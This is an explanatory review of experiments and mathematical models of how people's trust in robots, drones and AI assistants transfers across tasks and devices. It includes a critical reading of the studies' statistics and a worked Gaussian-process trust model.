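### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 32 people, mostly in their twenties, on a university campus. In the household part, a real one-armed robot worked in a lab that resembled a studio apartment. Six of its tasks involved picking up and placing an object, such as a lemon or a glass cup. The other six involved moving around the room, for example to the table or behind a person. In the driving part, participants wearing a virtual reality headset sat in the driver's seat of a simulated car. This part had six parking tasks and six road tasks, such as merging lanes or getting through a roundabout.

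Both parts followed the same steps:

1. Participants sorted the 12 tasks into four equal groups, with an easy group and a hard group in each category. "Easy" and "hard" therefore meant what each person thought was easy or hard for the robot.
2. They rated their trust in the robot's ability to do three of the tasks, from 1 to 7.
3. They watched the robot or car attempt two tasks from one of their four groups. Both attempts succeeded or both failed.
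4. They rated the same three tasks again.

Suppose a participant thinks that a bottle, an apple and a can of chips are easy to pick up, and she watches the robot pick up the bottle and the apple. Before and after watching, she might rate how much she trusts the robot to pick up the can (same category, same difficulty), pick up a glass cup (same category, harder) and go to the table (different category, also easy).

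The researchers avoided catastrophic failures, which might have destroyed all trust in the robot. Instead, the robot missed the object or went to the wrong place, and the car stopped too far ahead of the parking space or left the road and stopped.

### Trust in similar and dissimilar tasks

In the household part, trust ratings differed by an average of 0.28 points between tasks in the same category and 1.78 points between tasks in different categories. The driving part showed the same pattern less strongly. People's trust in the robot depended on the task it was doing.

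The change in trust after the demonstrations is better evidence of transfer than this gap, which may only reflect an existing belief that robots move well and grasp badly. In both parts, trust changed more for tasks in the category participants had just watched than for tasks in the other category. One participant who had seen the robot handle a bottle of soda trusted it with a can of chips because the two had similar shapes. Another, who had seen it fail, didn't trust it with a task that was "highly similar to the last two failed tasks".

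Trust also changed for tasks in the other category, which Soh and colleagues took as a sign of weaker transfer. This evidence is less convincing than it looks because they measured how far each rating moved, ignoring whether it rose or fell. If a third of participants went up a point by chance, a third went down a point and the rest didn't change, the average change would be 0.67, even though the group's average trust stayed the same. A control group that gave both ratings without watching anything would have shown how much ratings drift on their own. Such drift should affect similar and dissimilar tasks alike, so it doesn't explain why trust changed more for the similar ones.

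The sorting step may have exaggerated that difference. Participants who had just put the bottle and the can in one group could guess that the study was about groups of tasks, and may have rated the two alike for that reason.

Participants also filled in a general questionnaire about their trust in the robot. Their scores correlated at .93 to .94 with their trust in it for the task most similar to the ones they had watched, but at only .5 to .6 for the task from the other category. People rating their general trust in a robot seem to think mainly of what they have just seen it do. If the same holds for software, someone who last used a search engine to find a recipe may report a different level of trust in it than someone who last used it to look up a symptom.

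### Success on hard tasks and on easy ones

Soh and colleagues expected success on a hard task to carry over to easier ones more than the reverse. A robot that can pick up a glass cup without breaking it can presumably pick up a plastic one, but success with a plastic cup is little evidence that it can pick up a glass one.

To test this, they measured the gap between trust in the task participants had watched and trust in a harder or easier one. A small gap meant trust had carried over well. In the driving part, the average gap was 1.25 points when the other task was easier and 2.43 when it was harder, as they had predicted.

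For the household part, however, the gap printed in the paper is 2.0 for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones, the opposite of the result described in the text. The two means are probably swapped. The caption of the figure for this result agrees with the text that people who saw success on a difficult task trusted the robot with simpler ones, "but not vice-versa". The researchers' short summary, *Trust Dynamics and Transfer across Human-Robot Interaction Tasks* (2019), includes the same claim but not the means.

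The comparison is also very small. About half of the participants saw successes, and each of them watched either easy or hard tasks, which leaves about eight people in each group. For driving, the paper reports a p-value below .001, but its means and standard errors give a p-value of about .03.

Even with the means the right way round, a gap between two ratings is a poor measure of how far trust has moved. In this invented example, everyone starts with a trust of 5 in the easy task and 3 in the hard one:

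| What the participant watches | Trust in easy task | Trust in hard task | Gap afterwards | Rise for the task not watched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success on the easy task | 5 → 6 | 3 → 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Success on the hard task | 5 → 6 | 3 → 6 | 0 | 1 |

The gaps fit the predicted asymmetry, but trust in the unwatched task rose by one point whether participants watched the easy task or the hard one. The gap is larger in the top row only because people already trusted the robot less with the hard task. The result shows that after the robot succeeds at a hard task, people trust it about as much with easier tasks, but not that this success raises trust in easier tasks by more than success on an easy task raises trust in harder ones.

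The researchers expected the opposite pattern for failure, with failure on an easy task greatly reducing trust in the system on harder ones. One participant doubted that the robot could follow a moving person because it had failed to get around a stationary object. The averages leaned in the expected direction, but the differences were not significant at the 1% level the researchers used. With so few people in each group, a real effect could easily have failed to reach that level.

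### One robot, several tasks

The experiment is good evidence that people who have watched a robot work generalise from what they saw, and more readily to tasks they consider similar. It doesn't show that trust in one technology carries over to another that people haven't yet experienced. The household robot and the car had separate sets of tasks, and nobody tested whether watching the robot succeed made people trust the car. CLeAR NUS's *If you knew a robot could navigate around obstacles*, the research group's own account of the work, leaves open whether trust would transfer even to a new but similar robot.

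Before any demonstration, participants with more experience of robots had more trust in the ones in the study. But experience isn't the same as trust, and the link was significant only at the 10% level after correction for the number of tests.

Applying the findings to initial trust in a chatbot assumes that people generalise from a search engine to a chatbot as they do from one of a robot's tasks to another. They might, if transfer depends on how similar the tasks look. But a robot uses the same arm to pick up a bottle and a can, whereas a chatbot may share only a text box with the search engine.

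### Ability and intention

Participants in the 2018 experiment only rated their trust and had nothing to lose if the robot failed. Some of the same researchers then ran a larger online study in which 400 people had to make decisions while working with a simulated drone (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019, *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*). Half of them believed a robot controlled the drone, and the other half believed another player did.

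Participants first watched the drone search for targets in different weather. The drone was either good or bad at flying in poor weather, and it either took risks to find more targets or played it safe. For each mission, participants could let it choose where to go or give up points to take control, and the people with the most points had a chance of a $10 bonus. They then made similar decisions about mapping, which needed the same skill in bad weather, and about firefighting, which needed a different skill but involved the same choice between safety and risk. Participants didn't see the outcomes of these later missions.

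Among participants who thought they were working with a robot, ratings of the drone's ability differed by 14 points out of 100 between searching and mapping, and by 17 between searching and firefighting. Ratings of its willingness to take risks differed by 22 points between searching and mapping, and by 16 between searching and firefighting. Beliefs about ability therefore carried over better to mapping, which needed the same skill as searching, while beliefs about intention carried over better to firefighting, which posed the same kind of choice. Both effects were small, at three points for ability and six for risk.

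This suggests that "task similarity" covers at least two things, the knowledge that tasks require and the care they call for. The translator may see little in common between tax and prescription questions, and so learn nothing about the chatbot's medical knowledge from its tax answers. But if the chatbot told her to check the tax rule with an accountant, she may expect it to be just as careful about the prescription.

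People's decisions depended on both beliefs. Among participants who preferred the riskier option, rating the drone 20 points higher on risk-taking went with about 55% higher odds of leaving it in charge. Among those who preferred safety, the same increase went with about 30% lower odds. A model that included these beliefs as well as overall trust predicted decisions better than overall trust alone. Xie and colleagues pooled the decisions from all three tasks, so their analysis doesn't show whether people who had seen the drone search well were more willing to hand over the mapping than the firefighting.

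Participants who thought another person was flying the drone reported more trust in it but didn't leave it in charge significantly more often, so their ratings alone would have been misleading about their behavior.

### When the surroundings change too

*Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2024) found almost no transfer of trust when a robot moved to a new place. In virtual reality, 26 people worked for three minutes with a robot that repaired damaged tubes on a spaceship. They then met the same robot in a warehouse. For each of ten new tasks there, they rated the robot's capability and their trust in it from 1 to 5, and decided whether to give it the task or do it themselves. Another 25 people saw only the warehouse.

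The two groups had nearly the same trust in the robot across the ten tasks, with medians of 3.4 and 3.3, and did not differ significantly in how many tasks they gave it. Three of the warehouse tasks resembled something the robot had done on the spaceship: patrolling, using a tool and fixing broken equipment. Of these, trust differed only for the repair task, where the median was 3.5 among people who had worked with the robot and 2 among those who hadn't.

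Law and colleagues suggest this was because the robot's welder came out of its body only when needed, so people who had seen only the warehouse didn't know about it. If that is right, participants judged a new task using a fact about the robot's parts rather than a general belief that it was good at its work, which is how the competence route should work.

The researchers then gave a faulty robot to 33 more people, 29 of whom provided usable data. While they were learning the task, the robot misheard a command, failed to recognise a broken tube, got its welder stuck and forgot that it had already made a repair. Average trust in the robot in the warehouse was again about the same. These participants even trusted it more with broken equipment than people who had never seen it work did (a median of 3 against 2). But the robot recovered from its errors and fixed the tube, so this was a weak test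 of whether failure at one task lowers trust in another.

With about 25 people in each group, the study would miss an effect of half a standard deviation more often than not. It also compared separate groups, while Soh and colleagues compared each person's ratings before and after a demonstration, a design that detects smaller changes. The results are therefore compatible with some transfer between the spaceship and the warehouse, though probably not with a large effect on every task.

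In a third study, 52 people watched videos of the robot doing one warehouse task and then rated their trust in it for another. They did this for four pairs of tasks and afterwards rated how similar the tasks in each pair were. Similarity did not predict trust overall. When the researchers looked at each person separately, 12 trusted the robot more when the tasks were more similar, 23 trusted it less, and 17 showed no pattern. The researchers concluded that transfer depends on the individual.

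Four pairs per person are too few to support that conclusion. A correlation of four points can easily be strongly positive or negative by chance, so we would expect a mixture like this even if everyone reasoned the same way. The tasks also differed in how well they suit a robot. Someone may think that welcoming delivery people is very similar to telling them about a product, but still doubt that a robot can hold a conversation. A better test would ask about the same task after videos of similar and dissimilar tasks.

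Law and colleagues offer another idea worth testing. People may assume that a robot suits the place where they find it, since somebody presumably put it there for a reason. They would then trust a robot they met in a warehouse with warehouse work, whatever it did elsewhere. Similarly, the translator might trust a chatbot with her rent deduction because she found it inside her tax software, even if she had only seen it write limericks.

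### One AI assistant, three unrelated tasks

An experiment gives better evidence that trust carries over between dissimilar tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one AI assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

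People who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler model. Trusting people would give higher estimates in both tasks, which could account for part of this link. But the researchers randomized the order of the tasks, and participants also started a task with higher expectations if the AI had actually been more accurate in the previous one, which temperament can't explain.

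Participants' estimates also affected whether they let the AI answer. An estimate 10 points higher was associated with nearly 20% higher odds of doing so. If 3 of those 10 points carry over to the next task, the odds there rise by about 5%, which is a modest effect on behaviour.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as a departure from rational belief. This seems too strict. The same system does all three tasks, so its mistakes in one are some evidence about the others, and a rational user would give them some weight. The experiment can't show whether carry-over would have been greater between similar tasks, because no two of the three were much alike.

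### Errors on easy tasks

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the prediction about failure that Soh and colleagues couldn't confirm. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool that turned written requests into diagrams. In ten examples, the tool made one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex ones. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward each time it succeeded.

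More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People bid $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .16). But errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did. Anthis and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people thought a system was less accurate after it failed at something easy.

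The design may explain the weak result. Participants who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones, while those in the robot experiment saw only successes or only failures. If failure on an easy task lowers trust in the tool on harder tasks, and success on a hard task raises trust in it on easier ones, the two effects could largely cancel out.

The kind of error did matter to people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. Those who saw five errors bid clearly less when the errors were on easy diagrams. This result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs to be replicated. But these people are the most like first-time users, who may have to rely mostly on their own sense of what is easy.

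## A mathematical model of transfer between tasks

Suppose the translator has watched the chatbot correctly answer a question about rent deductions. She may now trust it more with travel expenses, slightly more with a letter to her landlord and hardly more with medical advice. A single trust score can't represent this, because it rises by the same amount for every task. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) therefore built models in which trust is a function that takes a task and returns a number between 0 and 1. They fitted the models to the ratings from their robot and car experiment.

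### From one number to a function

Many models of trust in robots represent trust as a single number. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), for example, represents a person's trust after each task as a value from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), which changes with the robot's record of performance. A single number makes sense when a robot repeats similar tasks. It works less well for a robot that people trust to cross a room but not to pick up a glass.

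In Soh and colleagues' models, each new observation changes the whole trust function. The new function depends only on the old one, the task the robot has just attempted and whether it succeeded, so trust has to summarise everything the person has seen before. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues, in which people used one AI assistant for three tasks, supports this assumption. Once the analysis included what people believed at the end of one task, the assistant's actual accuracy on that task didn't predict their expectations for the next (p = .46).

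### The Gaussian process

In the model, the robot has a hidden score for each task, which can be any positive or negative number. A higher score makes success more likely. A person doesn't know the scores, but for each task she has a best guess and some uncertainty around it, which together form a bell curve. Her guesses depend on each other, so if she learns that the robot is better than expected at picking up a bottle, her guess for picking up a can rises too. A Gaussian process is a set of connected bell curves like these, one for every possible task, including tasks she hasn't thought of yet.

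The model uses a prior mean, which is the best guess for each task before any observations, and a kernel, which is a formula for how closely the scores of two tasks are connected. The kernel represents task similarity.

They calculated it from written descriptions such as "Pick and place a glass cup". They replaced each word with a standard list of 50 numbers, chosen so that related words have similar lists, and averaged the lists. The model then reduced the average to three numbers, which place the task at a point in space. It learned how to do this from the trust ratings. If d is the distance between two points, the kernel is:

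similarity = exp(−d²)

Two tasks at the same point have a similarity of 1. Similarity falls to 0.8 at a distance of 0.47, to 0.5 at 0.83 and to 0.1 at 1.52.

People see whether the robot succeeds but not its score. The model therefore adds random noise to the score and counts the attempt as a success if the total is above zero. With a noise variance of 1, a score of 0 gives a 50% chance of success, a score of 1 gives 84% and a score of −1 gives 16%. Statisticians call this a probit model. Because of the noise, a capable robot sometimes fails, so one failure doesn't prove it is incapable.

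After each attempt, the model applies Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to the scores that predicted the outcome well. If the robot picks up the bottle, high scores for the bottle become more likely, and so do high scores for the can. The updated beliefs no longer form exact bell curves, so the model replaces them with the closest Gaussian process. One coefficient in this step moves the best guesses, and another reduces the uncertainty.

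The preprint's formula for the coefficient that reduces uncertainty is missing a square on its last term. It should be (Φ″/Φ − (Φ′/Φ)²)/σ², where Φ is the cumulative probability of the normal curve, Φ′ and Φ″ are its first and second derivatives, and σ² is the variance of score plus noise. In the example below, the variance for the task the person watched falls from 1 to 0.68 with the correct formula, but to 0.60 with the printed one.

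### What one success does to trust

Take a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1. Score plus noise is then equally likely to be above or below zero, so trust in every task starts at 0.50. If the person sees one success, her trust in a task with similarity k becomes:

trust = 1/2 + arcsin(k/2)/π

For each of the two tasks, the total of score and noise has a variance of 2 (1 + 1). The noise in one attempt is independent of the noise in the other, so the two totals have a covariance of k and a correlation of k/2. The probability that two such normal variables are both positive is 1/4 + arcsin(k/2)/(2π). Dividing this by 1/2, the probability of the success she saw, gives the formula.

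| Similarity to the task she watched | Trust before | Trust after one success | Trust after one failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the same task) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

If travel expenses have a similarity of 0.8 to rent deductions and medical advice has a similarity of 0.1, the translator's trust rises to 0.63 for travel expenses but only to 0.52 for medical advice. The researchers' approximation gives the same values to two decimal places.

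A second success at the same task would raise trust in that task from 0.67 to 0.75, and a third to 0.80. We get the same numbers if we pretend that she had seen one success and one failure before she started and calculate the share of successes, which is 1/2 at the start, then 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 after each success.

### Why similarity can't explain the easy-hard asymmetry

Similarity alone can't make success on a hard task carry over to easier tasks more than success on an easy task carries over to harder ones, because the kernel gives the same value in both directions. For example, if a plastic cup and a glass cup have a similarity of 0.5 and trust in both starts at 0.50, success with either raises trust in the other to 0.58, and failure lowers it to 0.42.

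The asymmetry has to come from people's prior beliefs. The researchers tried two ways of including them in the model. One let the prior mean vary with the task description, so that tasks that seem difficult start with a lower mean. The other added an imagined success and an imagined failure, which the model treated as if the person had seen them earlier. The model learned from the data which tasks these imagined observations should resemble.

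A simpler case with only one imagined observation shows how this works. Suppose the person starts as if she had once seen the robot fail at the hard task, and the hard and easy tasks have a similarity of 0.5. With the same variances as before, her trust would be:

| What she then watches | Trust in easy task | Trust in hard task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.420 | 0.333 |
| Success on the easy task | 0.603 | 0.397 |
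| Success on the hard task | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Failure on the easy task | 0.287 | 0.287 |
| Failure on the hard task | 0.379 | 0.250 |

After the robot succeeds at the hard task, she trusts it equally with both tasks, but after it succeeds at the easy task, her trust differs widely between them. The researchers reported the same pattern in their participants. Success on the hard task raises her trust in the robot on the easy task by 0.08, while success on the easy task raises her trust in it on the hard task by 0.06. Failure on the easy task lowers her trust in it on the hard task by about 0.05, and failure on the hard task lowers her trust in it on the easy task by about 0.04.

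We would expect this asymmetry from anyone who follows the rules of probability, whatever kernel they use. The rise in trust in the easy task after a hard success, divided by the rise in trust in the hard task after an easy success, always equals initial trust in the easy task divided by initial trust in the hard one. If someone who sees the tasks as related starts with trust of 0.9 in the easy task and 0.3 in the hard one, the first rise will be three times as large as the second. Success at the hard task is more surprising, so they learn more from it. An experiment that finds the asymmetry may therefore show only that participants thought one task was harder.

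### Trust from other technologies as imagined experience

Soh and colleagues describe the imagined observations as a summary of good and bad experiences that people may have had before the experiment, possibly with other machines. On this reading, the translator's years with the search engine give her imagined successes before she first opens the chatbot, and those successes are her transferred trust.

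The researchers didn't test this interpretation of the model. They didn't measure trust in any other technology, and they learned the imagined observations from all the participants in the training data, so these observations represent an average person's starting point. But the interpretation fits the argument by Sun and colleagues that trust in generative AI depends on infrastructure and devices as well as on the system's own performance.

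The kernel would then have to reflect both how closely the translator connects the two products and how alike the tasks are. Soh and colleagues note that the input to the trust function could include a robot's characteristics or its surroundings. One simple option is to multiply the two kinds of closeness. Suppose looking up a tax rule in a search engine and asking a chatbot for it have a task similarity of 0.8, and the translator's sense of the two products as a unit is 0.5. Then k is 0.4, and one imagined success with the search engine gives her an initial trust of 0.56 in the chatbot. If she learns that another company built the chatbot and her sense of unity drops to 0.1, her initial trust falls to 0.51.

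Imagined experience also affects how firmly people hold their initial trust. For a single task, Biswas and colleagues represent a belief as a number of imagined successes and failures. Seven successes and three failures give a trust of 0.70, and so do 70 successes and 30 failures. One wrong answer lowers trust to 0.64 (7/11) in the first case but only to 0.69 (70/101) in the second. Two people could therefore give the same answer on a questionnaire about initial trust but react differently to the chatbot's first mistake.

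Researchers can measure this firmness before anyone uses the system. Biswas and colleagues asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were correct and if it were wrong. The closer the two responses are, the more imagined experience the person is relying on. If trust in a familiar product transfers this way, people who often use a search engine they trust should give closer responses about its maker's new chatbot than people who rarely use it, as long as they see the products as connected.

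But people's initial beliefs also reflect their general tendency to trust automation. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, each additional point on a five-point scale of this tendency was associated with an initial estimate of the AI's accuracy that was about 8 points higher out of 100. A model fitted only to people's ratings of a new system would include both this tendency and any transferred trust in its prior.

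### The neural and hybrid versions

The Gaussian process assumes that people follow Bayes' rule. Soh and colleagues also built a neural network that instead learns from the data how trust changes. It keeps a list of numbers that summarises what the person has seen, and represents each task with another list of the same length. To predict trust in a task, it multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists, adds the products and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

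In an invented example with lists of only two numbers, a person's summary might be (2, −1) after she sees the robot move well but grasp badly. If going to the door has the list (0.9, 0.1), the total is 1.7 and trust is 0.85. If picking up a lemon has the list (0.2, 0.9), the total is −0.5 and trust is 0.38. The network could learn, for instance, that people react more strongly to failure than to success, but its thousands of internal numbers make it hard to tell which rule it has learned.

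The hybrid model keeps the Bayesian update and adds a correction from a small neural network. The correction was sometimes large even when the Bayesian part was close to zero. But removing the Bayesian part made the predictions worse, possibly because there was too little data to learn the whole update.

Biswas and colleagues give a more direct reason to doubt that people follow Bayes' rule exactly. Their participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required. In the example above, one success at the same task would then move trust from 0.50 to about 0.58 instead of 0.67.

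The researchers used each person's answers about hypothetical outcomes to calculate how far that person's beliefs should have moved. Careless answers would make the measured response look too weak, so the true figure may be closer to the Bayesian one. Many answers were unusable, and the strictest quality checks left 3,430 belief changes from 7,200 rounds. The estimated response was 52% of the Bayesian change under those checks and 47% under looser ones.

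### How well the models predicted trust

Soh and colleagues tested the models in two ways. They left out a tenth of the participants, trained on the rest and predicted the missing people's ratings. They also left out one of the 12 tasks in each part of the experiment and predicted trust in it. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between predicted and actual trust on a scale from 0 to 1:

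| Model | New household task | New driving task | New person, household | New person, driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid | 0.156 | 0.163 | 0.158 | 0.172 |
| Neural network | 0.166 | 0.174 | 0.173 | 0.175 |
| Gaussian process with imagined observations | 0.164 | 0.186 | 0.161 | 0.176 |
| Gaussian process with varying prior mean | 0.174 | 0.202 | 0.176 | 0.197 |
| Gaussian process with constant prior mean | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.175 | 0.208 |
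| Single trust number | 0.195 | 0.222 | 0.182 | 0.208 |
| Constant trust | 0.273 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.266 |

The hybrid model had the smallest error in all four tests. On new household tasks, its error was 0.156, compared with 0.195 for a model with a single trust number and 0.273 for one in which trust never changes. If the 1-to-7 ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the hybrid model was off by an average of about 0.9 points on the original scale, about a quarter of a point less than the single-number model.

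Some of that advantage doesn't come from transfer. The tests included ratings that people gave before they had watched the robot do anything. A model that starts with different levels of trust in different tasks can predict some of the differences between these ratings, which a model that represents trust as a single number can't do.

Comparing the single number with the Gaussian process that has a constant prior mean gives a better estimate of what similarity adds, because both start with equal trust in every task. The Gaussian process had a lower error by 0.021 on new household tasks and by 0.015 on new driving tasks, or roughly a tenth of a point on the original scale. It did no better for new people in the driving part. Adding imagined observations reduced the error further in every test, and in three of the four it helped more than similarity had. People's prior beliefs about the tasks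 therefore seem to matter at least as much as how similar the tasks are.

The new tasks weren't very different from the training tasks, either. For example, when the researchers left out the glass cup, the model had still learned from ratings for the plastic one. They also used preliminary runs to choose the models' settings, which may have made the more flexible models look better than they would on fresh data.

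### Trusting a robot to reach the moon

Soh and colleagues also used a trained model to predict trust for tasks outside the experiment. In their example, the robot had navigated around obstacles successfully but failed to pick up a lemon. The model predicted trust of 0.86 that the robot could "Go to the table" and 0.61 that it could "Pick up a banana". These predictions seem plausible, but the model also predicted trust of 0.83 that the robot could "Navigate to the moon".

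The error comes from the task descriptions. "Navigate to the moon" shares most of its words with ordinary household instructions, and the model has no information about distance or rockets. Averaging the words also discards their order, so the model represents "carry the cup past the dog" and "carry the dog past the cup" identically. A person would notice these differences. The kernel only roughly approximates the similarity people perceive, and is most likely to fail on tasks unlike those in the training data.

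The researchers suggest using more informative descriptions. Another option is to describe each task by how much of each ability it requires. A trip to the moon would then require far more than any household robot has, even if the task were described in familiar words. But someone would have to rate what every task requires, and people might disagree about this as much as they disagree about trust.

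### Later models

*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 that tested a mathematical model of trust. Some model people's trust in robots, and others model a robot's trust in people or in other robots. In 54 of the papers the model is purely deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same level of trust. The most common design is a weighted sum of factors such as success rate and speed. Another 28 use probabilistic models, and eight use machine learning. The review sorts models by their mathematics, so it doesn't show how many allow trust to differ between tasks.

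Biswas and colleagues (2026) used a simple model of transfer to estimate that about 3 points in every 10 carry over to the next task. The model uses the same number for every pair of tasks, so it treats grammar as equally similar to travel planning and to questions about pictures. Letting this number vary with how similar people find the tasks would bring the model closer to Soh and colleagues' kernel, but researchers would need many more than three tasks to estimate it.

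*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes the closest counterpart to the kernel for language models, a system trained to predict when seeing an answer to one question changes people's expectations about another. The system distinguishes the question people saw from the question they judged, so the effect can be stronger in one direction than the other.

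All these models concern whether a system can do a task. The drone experiment by Xie and colleagues suggests that a fuller model would need a separate function for what people think a system is trying to do. A single kernel can't represent firefighting and searching as far apart for beliefs about skill but close together for beliefs about risk.

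## Transfer between different machines, in success and in failure

Soh and colleagues changed the task but kept the same machine, whereas the translator knows the search engine and has to judge a different machine, the chatbot. Two experiments come closer to her situation. In them, people watched or used one device and were then asked about others.

### From a car to a drone

Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-device trust transfer*, showed 600 adults in Japan computer-animated videos of machines at work. Participants rated their trust in two machines, watched the first one succeed, and rated both again. The first was always a self-driving vehicle that had to park. For half the participants, the second was another self-driving vehicle that had to park, and for the other half it was a drone that had to carry luggage through a city.

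The researchers also varied who seemed to be operating the machines. A third of the participants saw only the machines. Another third saw a cartoon character, called Yellow or Blue, operate the first machine and then move to the second. The rest saw Yellow operate one machine and Blue the other. Each character had its own colour, name and voice.

Participants used seven-point scales to rate whether they could trust the second machine and whether it would succeed at its task. Both ratings rose in every group after the first machine succeeded. Trust rose less when each machine had its own character than when one character moved between them (p = .023), but neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no characters.

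The paper's claim that separate characters prevented trust from transferring is too strong. Trust in the second machine still rose significantly in the group with separate characters (p = .001), and the characters explained only about 1% of the variation in how much trust changed. They did not significantly affect whether people expected the second machine to succeed.

Whether the second machine was a vehicle or a drone made no detectable difference to how much general trust changed. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about a sixth of a standard deviation. This is surprising because the drone had a different task as well as a different body, and Soh and colleagues found that trust changed less for dissimilar tasks. Some participants explained that they saw both as automatic driving, and one expected the drone to do well because the parking had gone smoothly.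 They may have been judging the technology they thought the machines shared.

Some of the rise in trust may not have been transfer. As in Soh and colleagues' experiment, no control group rated the machines twice without watching anything in between. The researchers also didn't check whether participants had noticed that the two machines were different. Neither limitation affects the comparison between the characters, which suggests that a shared operator matters more than a shared appearance. This agrees with Stewart and Zhang's pretest, in which a perceived business tie predicted trust but perceived similarity didn't.

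### When an assistant moves to another device

Machines that share an operator may have the same face and voice, or the same memory of what the user has said. In *Migratable AI*, Tejwani, Moreno and colleagues (2020) varied the two independently. Their 72 participants acted out the morning of a job interview. At "home", they told an Alexa assistant their name and how they felt about the interview. At the interview site, a mobile robot greeted them and asked what they would like to drink, and a smart TV kept them company in the waiting room.

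For half of the participants, the robot and the TV took on the home assistant's voice and round, panda-like face. For the other half, the robot and the TV kept their own voices and faces. Independently of this, the devices either already had the information the participant had given the previous ones or had to ask for it again, which made four groups of 18.

Participants then rated all three devices and played a short money game with each. They had four tokens, worth $1 each if they kept them and $2 each to the other player if they gave them away. The game score combined the tokens they gave with the tokens they expected to get back, so only half of it measures behaviour. These were the averages across the devices, on a scale from 0 to 1:

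| Measure | Information moved | Information stayed | Identity moved | Identity stayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | .668 | .611 | .666 | .613 |
| Competence | .721 | .647 | .719 | .649 |
| Likeability | .777 | .710 | .770 | .717 |
| Social presence | .582 | .563 | .613 | .530 |
| Money game | .497 | .329 | .459 | .369 |

Moving the information significantly raised every score except social presence. Moving the identity significantly raised trust, competence and social presence, but not likeability (p = .081) or the game score (p = .065).

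Remembered information raised likeability by .067, and a familiar identity raised it by .053. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size, so they don't establish that identity works through competence alone while information also works through feeling. Likeability also differs from affective trust, since people can like a device without being willing to depend on it.

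Moving only identity or only information did little to raise trust. Each "moved" column in the table includes the group for which both moved, and that group accounts for almost all of the gain. The reported averages and significance tests imply that trust was about .72 in that group and between .61 and .62 in the other three. In the money game, the scores were about .61 when both moved, .39 when only information did, .31 when only identity did and .35 when neither did.

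Participants' comments suggest why. When only the information moved, some people disliked that an unfamiliar device knew what they had told another. One said that after this "I no longer trusted Alexa", so Alexa, the source, lost trust, as the more reputable company did in Stewart's 2006 experiment. When only the identity moved, a participant said it didn't feel as if "my agent was there". When both moved, one person thought the robot cared because it remembered that they were nervous. Another directly described trust transfer, saying that being familiar with Alexa had made it possible to trust the robot and the TV.

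A device that already has your name also gives better service than one that has to ask for it, so some of the effect of moving information may not come from transfer. Participants also rated the devices after talking to them, so the experiment didn't measure initial trust. It still suggests a risk for the translator's chatbot. If the chatbot mentioned something she had searched for last week but carried another company's name, she might trust both companies less.

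### When one AI's failure counts against others

People also generalise between AI systems that share no operator, face or memory. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested this for government services in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In the first, participants read a news article, adapted from a real case, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had dropped from 56 to 32 hours a week. The article blamed the drop on either an algorithm or a person. Participants then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes.

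The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for another algorithm and 4.84 for another person. The gap was about the same in a representative American sample and among people who worked or had trained in computing and technology. In a later study, scores on a test of AI knowledge made no detectable difference to the gap.

The researchers attribute the gap to people thinking that algorithms are more alike than people are. Participants did rate algorithms as more similar to each other than people are (5.60 against 4.46), and in a statistical model this accounted for most of the gap. In an experiment that gives better evidence, some participants read that states hire different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. Their average rating for a second algorithm was 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a second person, while those who didn't read this gave an average of 5.28. However, the text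 nearly stated the conclusion participants were meant to draw. The gap also disappeared when a person would make the final decision in the second state.

Perceived similarity mattered in Longoni and colleagues' study, but the difference between a truck and a drone didn't matter to Okuoka and colleagues' participants. This may be because people care about what they think is inside a machine. A truck and a drone look different but might run on the same kind of software, whereas Longoni and colleagues' text was about the software itself.

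In another of their studies, people generalised more from one algorithm to another (5.14) than from one brand to another (4.21). If that holds for chatbots, news that one company's chatbot failed could lower the translator's trust in another company's.

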